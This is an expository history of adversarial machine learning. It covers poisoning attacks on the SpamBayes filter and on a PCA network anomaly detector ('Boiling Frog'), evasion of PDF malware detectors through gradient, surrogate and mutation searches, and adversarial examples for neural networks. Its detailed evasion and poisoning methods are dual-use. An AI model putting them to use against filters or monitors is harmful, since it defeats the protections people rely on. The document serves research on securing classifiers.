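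To analyse a particular system, the defender also has to specify how much data the attacker can change. Huang and colleagues describe two models. In the insertion model, the attacker controls a small fraction of the examples and can make them anything. This suits e-mail, where a spammer can write any message but can send only a limited number. In the alteration model, the attacker can change every example, but only slightly. This suits a network monitor that records total traffic in each five-minute interval, since an attacker can add traffic to any interval but other users produce most of it.

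### Poisoning SpamBayes

The Berkeley group used the taxonomy to look for attacks others had neglected. The known attacks on spam filters were mostly exploratory integrity attacks, so the group tried causative availability attacks, which make a filter block legitimate mail, on SpamBayes, a filter people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. A spammer might want to block legitimate mail because users who keep losing messages will probably turn the filter off and see the spammer's advertisements. A company might want to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid.

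In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) assume an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, for example every week, on all the mail its members receive. An attacker can therefore get messages into the training set by sending them. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker can write the body of a message but not freely choose its headers, and that the filter always trains on attack messages as spam. The second restriction is realistic, since a person sorting the mail by hand would also label them as spam.

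SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word. Nelson and colleagues showed that adding a word also never lowers the expected spam score of the victim's next legitimate message. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word. The researchers approximated this with a dictionary attack, in which each message contains an entire word list. One list was the Aspell English dictionary, with 98,568 words. Another was the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings that dictionaries leave out.

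They first tested the attack on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the filter became too inaccurate to be of any use to most users. Nelson repeated the test in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) with 2,000 messages, three quarters of them spam. Barreno and colleagues gave detailed figures in 2010 for training sets of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is about ten messages. The table shows how SpamBayes then labelled legitimate mail.

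| Attack messages, 1% of training data | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

A small number of attack messages is enough because most words are rare. These messages hardly change the score of a common word, which reflects hundreds of messages, but they can change the score of a rare word a lot, since it may reflect only two or three. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, but several probably will, and the dictionary attack has raised the scores of nearly all rare words. Graham-Cumming's random strings of letters could not have this effect because no legitimate message would contain them.

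The attacker has to send much more text than the figure of 1% suggests. In the test with 10,000 messages, 204 messages containing the Usenet list had about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Such long messages would be easy to notice, and Nelson and colleagues did not consider a user who inspects the training data and removes them.

Their other attack, the focused attack, aims to block a particular message and requires some knowledge of its contents. To stop a competitor's bid, for example, the attacker sends spam containing the names of the competitor's company, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, using a training set of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker guessed each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's label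 for 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half of the words, the filter mislabelled the target 32% of the time. (The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but they are 6% of 5,000.)

These experiments show that the attacks work on a real filter with realistic mail, but not that spammers were using them. Nelson's thesis reproduces some real messages that look suspiciously like the attack emails. They contain many rare words and advertise nothing, though their senders may have had another purpose.

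### Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs too much. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues mathematically analysed a simple detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats every point inside as normal. The detector then retrains on the points it has accepted. An attacker wants it to accept some point G that is currently outside the sphere.

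The attacker's best move is to add points just inside the sphere, on the line from its centre to G. The detector accepts them, and the next retraining moves the centre towards G. Adding all the points at once moves the centre by at most one radius, so the attacker can move it further by spreading them over many rounds of retraining. But earlier points remain in the average, which makes the centre increasingly hard to move.

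If the detector starts with N genuine points, moving the centre by D radii requires at least

N(e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 genuine points, this is about 1,700 points for one radius, 6,400 for two and 19,000 for three. The exponential growth favours the defender, but it depends on the detector keeping all its past data. Huang and colleagues point out that such a detector also becomes slower and slower to adapt to legitimate changes.

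The group then attacked a more realistic detector that monitors a network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions account for nearly all the normal variation. The detector raises an alarm when the current traffic departs too far from these directions.

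An attacker who controls one point where traffic enters the network can send irregular extra traffic, called chaff, along the route they plan to flood. The chaff increases the variation on that route, so PCA learns to treat large changes there as normal. When the flood comes, it deviates too little from the learned pattern to cause an alarm. This is a causative integrity attack, and it is targeted because the attacker cares about only one route.

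In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested the attack on data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 nodes and 54 links, using 2,016 measurements a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. After a week of chaff that increased traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 4%, this rate doubled, and with a 10% increase it rose to 24%. Huang and colleagues later reported a rise from 3.67% to 28% for a 10% increase. These figures are for an attacker who knows the current traffic at the point of entry and adds more chaff when traffic is already high. An attacker who added chaff at random did less well.

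A more patient attacker can add more chaff each week. The researchers called this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heated water. Each week, the detector removes the anomalies it has found and retrains on the rest of that week's traffic. The first week's chaff is small enough to pass as normal, so it stays in the training data, and the retrained detector lets slightly more through the next week.

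The researchers tested attacks that increased the chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% each week. At 5%, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Increases of 5% or 15% greatly raised the share of missed floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect, but were harder to notice. Unlike the spherical detector, the PCA detector retrained only on the previous week's traffic, so older traffic did not limit how far new data could shift it.

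### Defences and their limits

Barreno and colleagues described their first proposals, in 2006, as speculative. One was regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated rules to the errors that the learner tries to minimise:

Σ L(f(x), y) + λJ(f)

Here J(f) measures how complicated the rule f is, and λ sets how much weight that complexity gets. A larger λ reduces the influence of legitimate examples as well as the attacker's. They also suggested moving the decision boundary at random, which makes attacks harder but increases ordinary errors. A third idea was to deceive the attacker, for instance by appearing to permit a certain intrusion and then watching for anyone who tries it.

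The group developed and tested a defence for SpamBayes, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It trains one filter with a new message and another without it, then compares their accuracy on a set of labelled messages. If the new message lowers accuracy too much, RONI leaves it out of the training data. In the 2010 experiments, RONI rejected every dictionary attack message, and the filter again labelled 95% of legitimate mail correctly. When there was no attack, RONI also rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. This reduced accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, possibly because some ordinary messages are poor training data.

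RONI did poorly against focused attacks. When the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI rejected only 25% of the attack messages, and the filter labelled just 21% of the targets legitimate. A focused attack aims to make the filter misclassify one future message, which may not resemble the known messages that RONI tests on. RONI could also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which are the most important for training the filter. Testing every message made training roughly 100 times slower, although the researchers had not tried to optimise the procedure.

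Nelson and colleagues also proposed adjusting the two thresholds that separate legitimate, unsure and spam messages. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so higher thresholds might still separate them. Adjusting the thresholds is not a reliable defense against a focused attack, which raises the target's score relative to other messages.

Adding more principal components did not help the network monitor. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaced PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme values. Ordinary PCA finds the directions with the most variance, and because variance depends on squared distances, a few bursts of chaff can have a large effect. Antidote measures spread by the median distance from the median, which a minority of extreme values can change only slightly. In Nelson's comparison, the two detectors performed similarly on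 clean data, but 10% chaff significantly degraded the PCA detector and only slightly affected Antidote.

Defenders had less to rely on against exploratory attacks. Lowd and Meek's attacker works out a linear classifier's weights before choosing the best disguise. Huang and colleagues describe later work by their group in which the attacker skips this step and searches directly for an input that gets through with little change. If the amount of change is measured by adding up the changes to each feature, the search needs only polynomially many queries for any classifier with a convex set of inputs on one side of its boundary. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a solid sphere. Real attackers have to send actual e-mails instead of lists of numbers, and polynomially many queries may still be too many. However, they don't need to find the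 smallest change that works, only one that is small enough.

In one promising response, Battista Biggio and colleagues at the University of Cagliari combined several spam classifiers, each trained on a random selection of the data or features. The combination was no more accurate than a single classifier in normal use, but it performed significantly better under attack. Nobody knew whether randomisation increased the number of queries an attacker needed, and in 2011 Huang and colleagues knew of no proven defence against evasion.

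Barreno and colleagues also considered a defender who runs several classifiers and gives more weight to those that have done well. Some such methods guarantee that, over time, the average loss approaches that of the best single classifier, even if the attacker controls all the data. The guarantee is of little use if the same attack defeats every classifier.

### How the field got its name

The field had several names at first. Dalvi and colleagues used the term "adversarial classification" in 2004, and Lowd and Meek used "adversarial learning" in 2005. The 2006 Berkeley paper listed "adversarial learning" among its keywords, but over the next few years the group usually wrote of "secure learning", meaning learning that succeeds under adversarial conditions.

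The full phrase "adversarial machine learning" was in use by 2007. That year Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Pavel Laskov of the Fraunhofer institute FIRST and the University of Tübingen organised the workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. According to its description, one of the workshop's main purposes was to examine "adversarial machine learning problems" across different security applications. The organisers also wanted to start a dialogue between security researchers and machine learning researchers.

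In January 2008, Laskov (2008) called for papers for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that he and Lippmann would edit. The issue appeared in November 2010 as "Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments" and included the full version of the Berkeley taxonomy, which Barreno and colleagues had submitted in April 2008.

Security researchers had started their own annual workshop, AISec, in 2008. Doug Tygar of the Berkeley group gave an invited talk there in 2010, "Adversarial Machine Learning", about the group's work on secure learning. Huang, Tygar and three colleagues expanded the talk into a paper of the same name and presented it at the fourth AISec in Chicago in October 2011. The paper called adversarial machine learning "an emerging field of study". The phrase was already at least four years old, but the paper defined it and linked it to the taxonomy.

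By then the Berkeley group had spread out. Blaine Nelson had moved to Tübingen and Benjamin Rubinstein to Microsoft Research, and Ling Huang worked at Intel's laboratory in Berkeley. At the same AISec workshop, Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011) presented *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, a collaboration between Tübingen and Cagliari. In 2012 the same three researchers published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which extended poisoning from simple anomaly detectors to support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier.

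In September 2012, researchers from Berkeley, Tübingen and Cagliari also organised a workshop on machine learning for computer security at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Some sources date the workshop to 2013, when the participants' manifesto appeared. In 2019, Cambridge University Press published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a textbook by Anthony Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar. Its case studies include the poisoning of the PCA detector.

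## The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability as a formal model, 2012 to 2018

The Berkeley taxonomy gave defenders names for attacks, but not a way to measure how much damage an attack would do to a particular classifier. Researchers usually devised a separate test for each application to measure this. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) proposed a general procedure in which the designer states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and assumes that the attacker acts rationally. The designer can then compute the best attack under these assumptions and try it before releasing the classifier.

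*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, gives the fullest version of the model.

### The attacker's goal

The attacker's goal has three parts. Two of them, the security violation and the attack specificity, come from the Berkeley taxonomy. Biggio and Roli add error specificity, which describes whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. For example, a robot might have to recognise 28 kinds of household object. An attacker who wants it to mistake a bottle of detergent for a cup seeks a specific error, while one who would accept any wrong answer seeks a generic error. The distinction does not apply to a spam filter, which has only two classes.

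The designer then expresses the goal as a quantity for the attacker to maximise or minimise. For an indiscriminate integrity attack on a spam filter, this could be the share of spam that gets through. An attacker who wants to reconstruct one user's fingerprint from a recognition system's answers might try to minimise the number of queries.

### The attacker's knowledge

Earlier work had described the attacker's knowledge only in general terms. Biggio and Roli write it as a list of four components:

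θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data and X is the set of features. f is the learning algorithm, including the quantity it minimises during training, and w is the set of parameters it learns, such as the scores in a spam filter. A hat over a symbol means the attacker has only an approximation of that component.

| Setting | θ | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | Everything |
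| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The features and the algorithm, plus data from a similar source |
| Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The features, plus similar data and a substitute algorithm |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Approximations of all four |

Assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge lets the designer test a worst case. The surrogate learner setting also covers an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds it too hard to attack directly, and so prepares the attack on an algorithm that is easier to work with.

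The last row contains approximations instead of blanks because Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker never has zero knowledge. The attacker always knows what the classifier is for, and therefore roughly what its training data look like, even in the attacks that several papers had reported as needing only the classifier's answers to queries. For example, a program that distinguishes between animals must have learned from pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes can affect the features. If a malware detector runs each program and monitors its behaviour, adding code that never runs will not change the result, and the attacker will learn nothing from trying it.

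### The attacker's capability and the best attack

Capability consists of the attacker's influence, which is causative or exploratory as in the Berkeley taxonomy, and the limits on what the attacker can manipulate. These limits depend on the application. A virus writer can rearrange a virus only in ways that leave it working, and a spammer can't alter other people's mail. The 2014 version also covers how many examples of each class the attacker controls and whether the attacker can change the proportions of the classes, for instance by sending more spam.

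The best attack is then the solution to a constrained maximisation:

D_c* ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

Here D_c is the attacker's original material, such as a set of unaltered advertisements. Φ(D_c) contains every altered version the attacker can produce, and D_c′ is one of these versions. The function A measures how well that version serves the attacker's goal, judged using the attacker's knowledge θ. "Arg max" means the version for which A is largest, and the star marks that version. The symbol ∈ ("is one of") allows for ties.

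In an evasion attack, the attacker can treat each input separately. Suppose that the classifier gives an input x a score g(x) and flags it if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from x⁰ and looks for

x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where ĝ is the attacker's estimate of g, d measures the amount of change, and d_max is the most change allowed. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer looked for the cheapest change that would get a message through. This attacker has a fixed budget and uses it to push the score as low as possible, because a small adjustment of the threshold would catch an input that only just gets through. For example, an advertisement containing "free" and "click" scores 3 on the toy filter. Disguising "click" brings the score down to 2, which is just low enough, while disguising "free" costs the same and brings it down to 1. If the defender lowers the threshold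 from 2 to 1.5, the filter catches the first version but not the second.

For a poisoning attack that aims to cause as many errors as possible, A is the loss L that the poisoned classifier suffers on clean data:

maximise L(D_val, w*), where w* are the parameters learned from D_tr and D_c′ together

D_tr is the legitimate training data, D_c′ is the poison, and D_val is a separate clean set on which the attacker measures the damage. The poisoning problem takes much more work to solve than evasion because the attacker has to retrain the classifier each time the poison changes.

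### A detector that seemed to resist attack

In 2013, two papers on malicious PDF files showed how much a security test depends on the attack it uses. PDF files can contain programs, which makes them useful for spreading malware. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) described a detector that looks at how a file's parts are arranged and ignores what they contain. A PDF is roughly a tree of objects, and each feature the detector uses is a path through the tree. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a program that runs when somebody opens the file. In laboratory tests, the detector caught 99.88% of malicious files.

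Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about it but could only add structure to a file, since removing parts might disable the malicious code. They took the harmless file that the classifier was most confident about and copied all its features into the descriptions of 5,000 malicious files. This reduced the detection rate of a linear support vector machine (SVM) to about 50%. They also tested an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its closeness to training examples and can therefore draw a curved boundary. It missed 28 of the 5,000 files before the attack and 30 afterwards.

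They reported this as a success rate of 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. They said they could not rigorously explain this robustness, but suspected that the kernel hid the important features behind a transformation that was hard to invert. They also speculated that classifiers that are easier to interpret are easier to evade.

Later that year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, showed that the attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. An SVM with an RBF kernel computes the score

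g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where each xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is +1 if it is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, αᵢ is its learned weight, and b is a constant. The larger γ is, the faster an example's influence fades with distance. This function has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature increases. The attacker calculates the gradient for the current file, changes the features a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and calculates it again. If a step exceeds the allowed amount of change, the attacker moves back to the edge of the permitted region. The process ends when the score stops falling.

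A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so adding a given feature changes the score by the same amount whatever else the file contains. This helps explain why wholesale copying worked against the linear SVM. With an RBF kernel, the effect of one feature depends on all the others, so the attacker has to recalculate the gradient after every step. Biggio and Roli later judged that the copying attack was in effect designed for linear classifiers.

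Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested the gradient attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers' features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects in a file. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The detection threshold allowed 0.5% of harmless files to be flagged. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. SVMs with an RBF kernel were somewhat harder to evade, but the attack succeeded against them too.

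Neural networks, which pass the features through layers of simple connected units, at first seemed much more robust. Far from the boundary, however, a network's score hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero and the search stops almost immediately. The researchers therefore gave the attacker a second aim, to resemble legitimate files:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum covers n files that the classifier accepts as legitimate. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h determines what counts as close, and λ sets the importance of resemblance. The attacker now minimises F, which still gives the search a useful direction where the classifier's score is flat. With this addition, the attack evaded neural networks far more often, which showed that much of their apparent robustness had come from a weak search. It also did better against some SVMs with an RBF kernel. It did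 worse against linear SVMs, because moving towards legitimate files used up some of the attacker's allowed changes unnecessarily.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks using PDF files, credits gradient attacks of this kind with first showing that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable. But the 2013 experiment used keyword counts instead of structural paths, so it did not test Šrndić and Laskov's detector.

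Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, did test the detector, by then called Hidost. Their attacker sees only the score the detector gives each file. A program randomly deletes, inserts and replaces objects in a malicious PDF, then opens each variant in an isolated virtual machine to check that it still does harm. The variants the detector scores as least malicious go on to the next round. For each of the 500 test files, the program found a variant that evaded Hidost and still did harm. Unlike Šrndić and Laskov's attacker, this one could remove objects as well as add them.

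The test files came from the candidates that Hidost recognised before the attack, only 502 of 1,384. The experiment also supports the argument that an attacker never has quite zero knowledge. Xu and colleagues had to assume that the attacker knew the detector examined the structure of files, because a detector that examined the embedded programs would have required different changes.

Biggio and Roli conclude that a system's survival of an attack designed for a different system is not useful evidence of its security against a stronger attack. They want researchers to compare systems under the same worst-case threat model.

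### Surrogate models and transferability

An attacker who doesn't know a classifier's parameters cannot calculate its gradient, but can train a surrogate model and attack that instead. The attacker collects examples similar to the classifier's training data, queries the target for their labels if possible, and trains the surrogate on them. The attacker then computes an attack against the surrogate and sends the result to the target. The attack transfers if it also works on the target.

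Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained their surrogates on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. The resulting attacks evaded the target almost as often as attacks computed with perfect knowledge. Using the target's labels for these files instead of the true ones made little difference, because the target classified nearly all of them correctly. Keeping the parameters and the training data secret therefore gave these detectors little protection. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show that such attacks transfer, at least when the surrogate uses the same algorithm as the target.

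In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service already in use, in which 1,000 decision trees vote on whether a file is malicious. A tree's output changes in jumps, so there is no gradient to follow, and the attacker needs a different kind of model as a surrogate. They still expected attacks on the surrogate to transfer to PDFrate, because different learning methods pick up many of the same statistical patterns in the data.

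The attacker knew 135 of PDFrate's 202 features from its documentation. Inserting text into a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate reads let the attacker set 35 of these features freely and increase another 33. The features affected one another, which made it hard to turn a computed attack into a real file. In one case, the algorithm computed a target file size of −426,760, and the finished file had a size of 26,782. The attacks still worked. For 100 malicious files, the share of trees voting "malicious" fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33% when the attacker knew only the features. When the attacker also knew the type of classifier and had its training data, the median was only slightly lower, at about 28%.

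However, knowledge of the features may have been essential. Šrndić and Laskov considered eight combinations of high and low knowledge about the features, the training data and the classifier. They tested only the four in which the attacker knew the features well, because they knew of no technique for the other four.

### Reactive and proactive defence

A reactive defender waits for an attack, analyses it and then changes the system. Biggio and Roli give the example of image spam. In 2005, spammers began putting their text into images, which text-only filters could not analyse. Defenders responded by recording the signatures of known spam images and using software to read the text in images. The spammers then added visual noise similar to that in CAPTCHAs. Defenders next trained classifiers on the visual properties of the images.

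Before releasing a system, a proactive defender models an attacker, simulates the attack, measures the damage and adds a countermeasure if the damage is serious. Biggio, Fumera and Roli expect this to slow the arms race, though they do not claim that it ends it, because the attacker needs more time and skill to find a weakness that the defender has missed.

PDFrate shows how a proactive defence can fail. Its designers anticipated an attacker who would disguise the six most important features with random values typical of harmless files. They found that adding some examples of this attack to the training data stopped it. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that the defence worked against that attack, but detection fell below 10% when they used a different one.

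Biggio and Roli consider reactive defence more convenient and effective than proactive defence in some applications, especially if defenders detect new attacks early and retrain often. They suggest, for example, setting up deliberately vulnerable online services to collect new spam and malware.

### Security evaluation curves

The result of a simulated attack depends on how much the attacker may change. Biggio, Fumera and Roli therefore repeat the test, raising the limit on these changes each time. A graph of the classifier's performance against the limit is called a security evaluation curve. The curve starts at the ordinary test result, where the limit is zero, and falls more slowly for a more secure classifier.

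To build the test data for each point, they treat each class y as a mixture of altered and unaltered examples:

p(x|y) = p(x|y, altered) p(altered|y) + p(x|y, unaltered) p(unaltered|y)

The unaltered examples keep their original distribution, so the stationarity assumption still holds for them. To simulate a spammer who disguises every message, the tester alters all the spam in the test set and leaves the legitimate mail unchanged.

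They first used the method to choose among eight spam filters, each pairing one of two linear learning algorithms with one of four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The filters learned from 10,000 e-mails and were almost equally accurate on the next 10,000. The attacker knew every parameter and could add or disguise a fixed number of words in each message. As that number rose, the filters' performance fell at very different rates, and at 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every limit, and it was as accurate as the others without an attack.

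A poisoning test on a network intrusion detector with an RBF kernel showed a tradeoff between performance on clean data and resistance to poisoning. On clean data, γ = 0.5 gave slightly better results than γ = 0.01. Once about 1% of the training data was poison, γ = 0.01 did better, and its performance hardly changed until the share of poison passed 30%. A large γ puts a narrow peak around each training example, including the attacker's, so the detector learns to accept traffic that resembles the poison.

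A third test used an identity check that combined a face scan with a fingerprint scan. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system normally let in 0.1% of impostors. It let in 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint, although many people had expected that an impostor would have to fake both. Real copies are rarely perfect, so these figures may be too pessimistic.

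The results of such tests depend on the data and on how good the simulated attack is, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli acknowledge that their method offers only general guidance on how to simulate one. If the attacker can change only a limited number of words, the tester can find the best attack on a linear filter by changing the words with the largest scores first. A gradient search on a nonlinear classifier may miss the best attack, as it did with the neural networks, and the curve will then make the classifier look safer than it is.

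The toy filter is simple enough that a curve can be calculated by hand. Suppose a spammer has three advertisements. The first contains "free" and "click", the second adds "prize", and the third adds both "prize" and "winner". The spammer's budget limits the total cost of the changes to each message. As before, disguising "prize" costs 3 and any other change costs 1. The table shows the lowest score each advertisement can reach. The filter flags scores above 2.

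| Budget | First advertisement | Second advertisement | Third advertisement | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 of 3 |

With a budget of 3, for example, the spammer gets the third advertisement through by disguising "winner" and "free" and adding "meeting", which removes 7 points.

A designer could compare this filter with one that spreads its scores more evenly, giving each of the four spam words +2 and each of the two good words −1, and flagging totals above 1.5. Like the original, this filter catches all three advertisements when there is no attack. It still catches all three when the spammer has a budget of 1, two at a budget of 2, one at 3 and none at 4. However, it blocks any legitimate message whose only listed word is "click", which the original filter would accept.

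The curve for the original filter rests on the following threat model.

| Part of the model | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Security violation | Integrity: the spammer wants spam to reach the inbox |
| Attack specificity | Indiscriminate: any of the advertisements will do |
| Error specificity | Irrelevant, since there are only two classes |
| Knowledge | Perfect: the six words, the rule for adding their scores, every score and the threshold |
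| Influence | Exploratory: the spammer changes messages after training, and the filter stays the same |
| Limits on manipulation | The spammer can disguise or add any listed word, up to the budget for each message, and cannot alter legitimate mail |
| Strategy | Reach the lowest possible score within the budget |

The knowledge row omits training data because they would not help a spammer who already has the scores. Other changes to the model can matter a great deal. A spammer who does not know that "meeting" and "thesis" are good words can only disguise the bad ones. A budget of 3 then gets only the first advertisement through, while the second requires 4 and the third requires 5.

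## Deep learning and a second vocabulary, 2013 to 2018

In 2013, while Biggio and colleagues were evading malware detectors, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered a similar attack, though they were not thinking about attackers. They wanted to understand what deep neural networks had learned, and described their findings in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Deep neural networks have many layers, and had recently become the best programs for recognising images and speech.

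### What Szegedy and colleagues found

Szegedy and colleagues first asked whether individual units in a network represent meaningful features, such as a particular stroke in a handwritten digit. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then did the same for a random combination of units. The features shared within each set were equally clear, so single units seemed no more meaningful than random combinations.

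Szegedy and colleagues then looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. The changes they found were almost invisible, although Biggio and Roli report that the group had expected obvious changes to the object or its background. The group called the altered images "adversarial examples".

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for a change r that would

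minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l

where f is the network's classification, ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. They therefore minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l, and tried different weights.

With this method they made AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network, label various pictures as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

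Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made for one network could cause errors in another trained on different data. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Examples made for the first network caused errors 5.9% of the time on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

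"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered among normal images, much as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. A random test would almost never hit a pocket, but almost every image would have one nearby.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear classifier. A change η to the input changes the classifier's score by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change to its input. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every input by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

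εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. For example, suppose that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1 and that ε is 0.007.

| Number of inputs | Change in score if every change matches its weight's sign | Typical change in score if the signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) | 105 | 0.27 |

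The matched changes all push the same way, while random changes mostly cancel out, so the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n. The example assumes that weights stay the same size as inputs are added. If the weights shrink, the matched changes have less effect. The toy spam filter has only six inputs, and each word is either present or absent, so its attacker has to make a few large changes instead of many tiny ones.

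Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. An attacker can therefore treat the network as linear near a given image and use the change

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's parameters, and J is the loss that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases, and "sign" keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The attack uses this gradient to adjust the image and raise the loss, instead of adjusting the parameters to lower it as training does. Goodfellow and colleagues called the attack the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation, while the earlier method needed a long search.

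With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. In the paper's main example, which used a photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network.

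Because the attack took so little computation, they could also generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. This reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Like Dalvi and colleagues' filter, the network was tested against the attack it was designed to withstand, so the result does not show how it would perform against a stronger one.

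The linear explanation also accounts for transferability. If two models learn similar weights for the same task, a change that makes one misclassify an input will probably make the other misclassify it too. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

Later measurements contradicted part of this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version did not lie in a single region where the network is exactly linear, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic for linear classifiers still holds and the attack still works, but the attack's success does not prove the explanation.

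### Measuring the size of a change

Deep learning researchers call the attacker's change to an input a perturbation and usually limit its size, as measured by a norm. The three common norms are L0, which counts how many input values change; L2, the Euclidean length of the perturbation; and L∞, the largest change to any single value. Goodfellow and colleagues limit L∞, while Szegedy and colleagues minimise L2.

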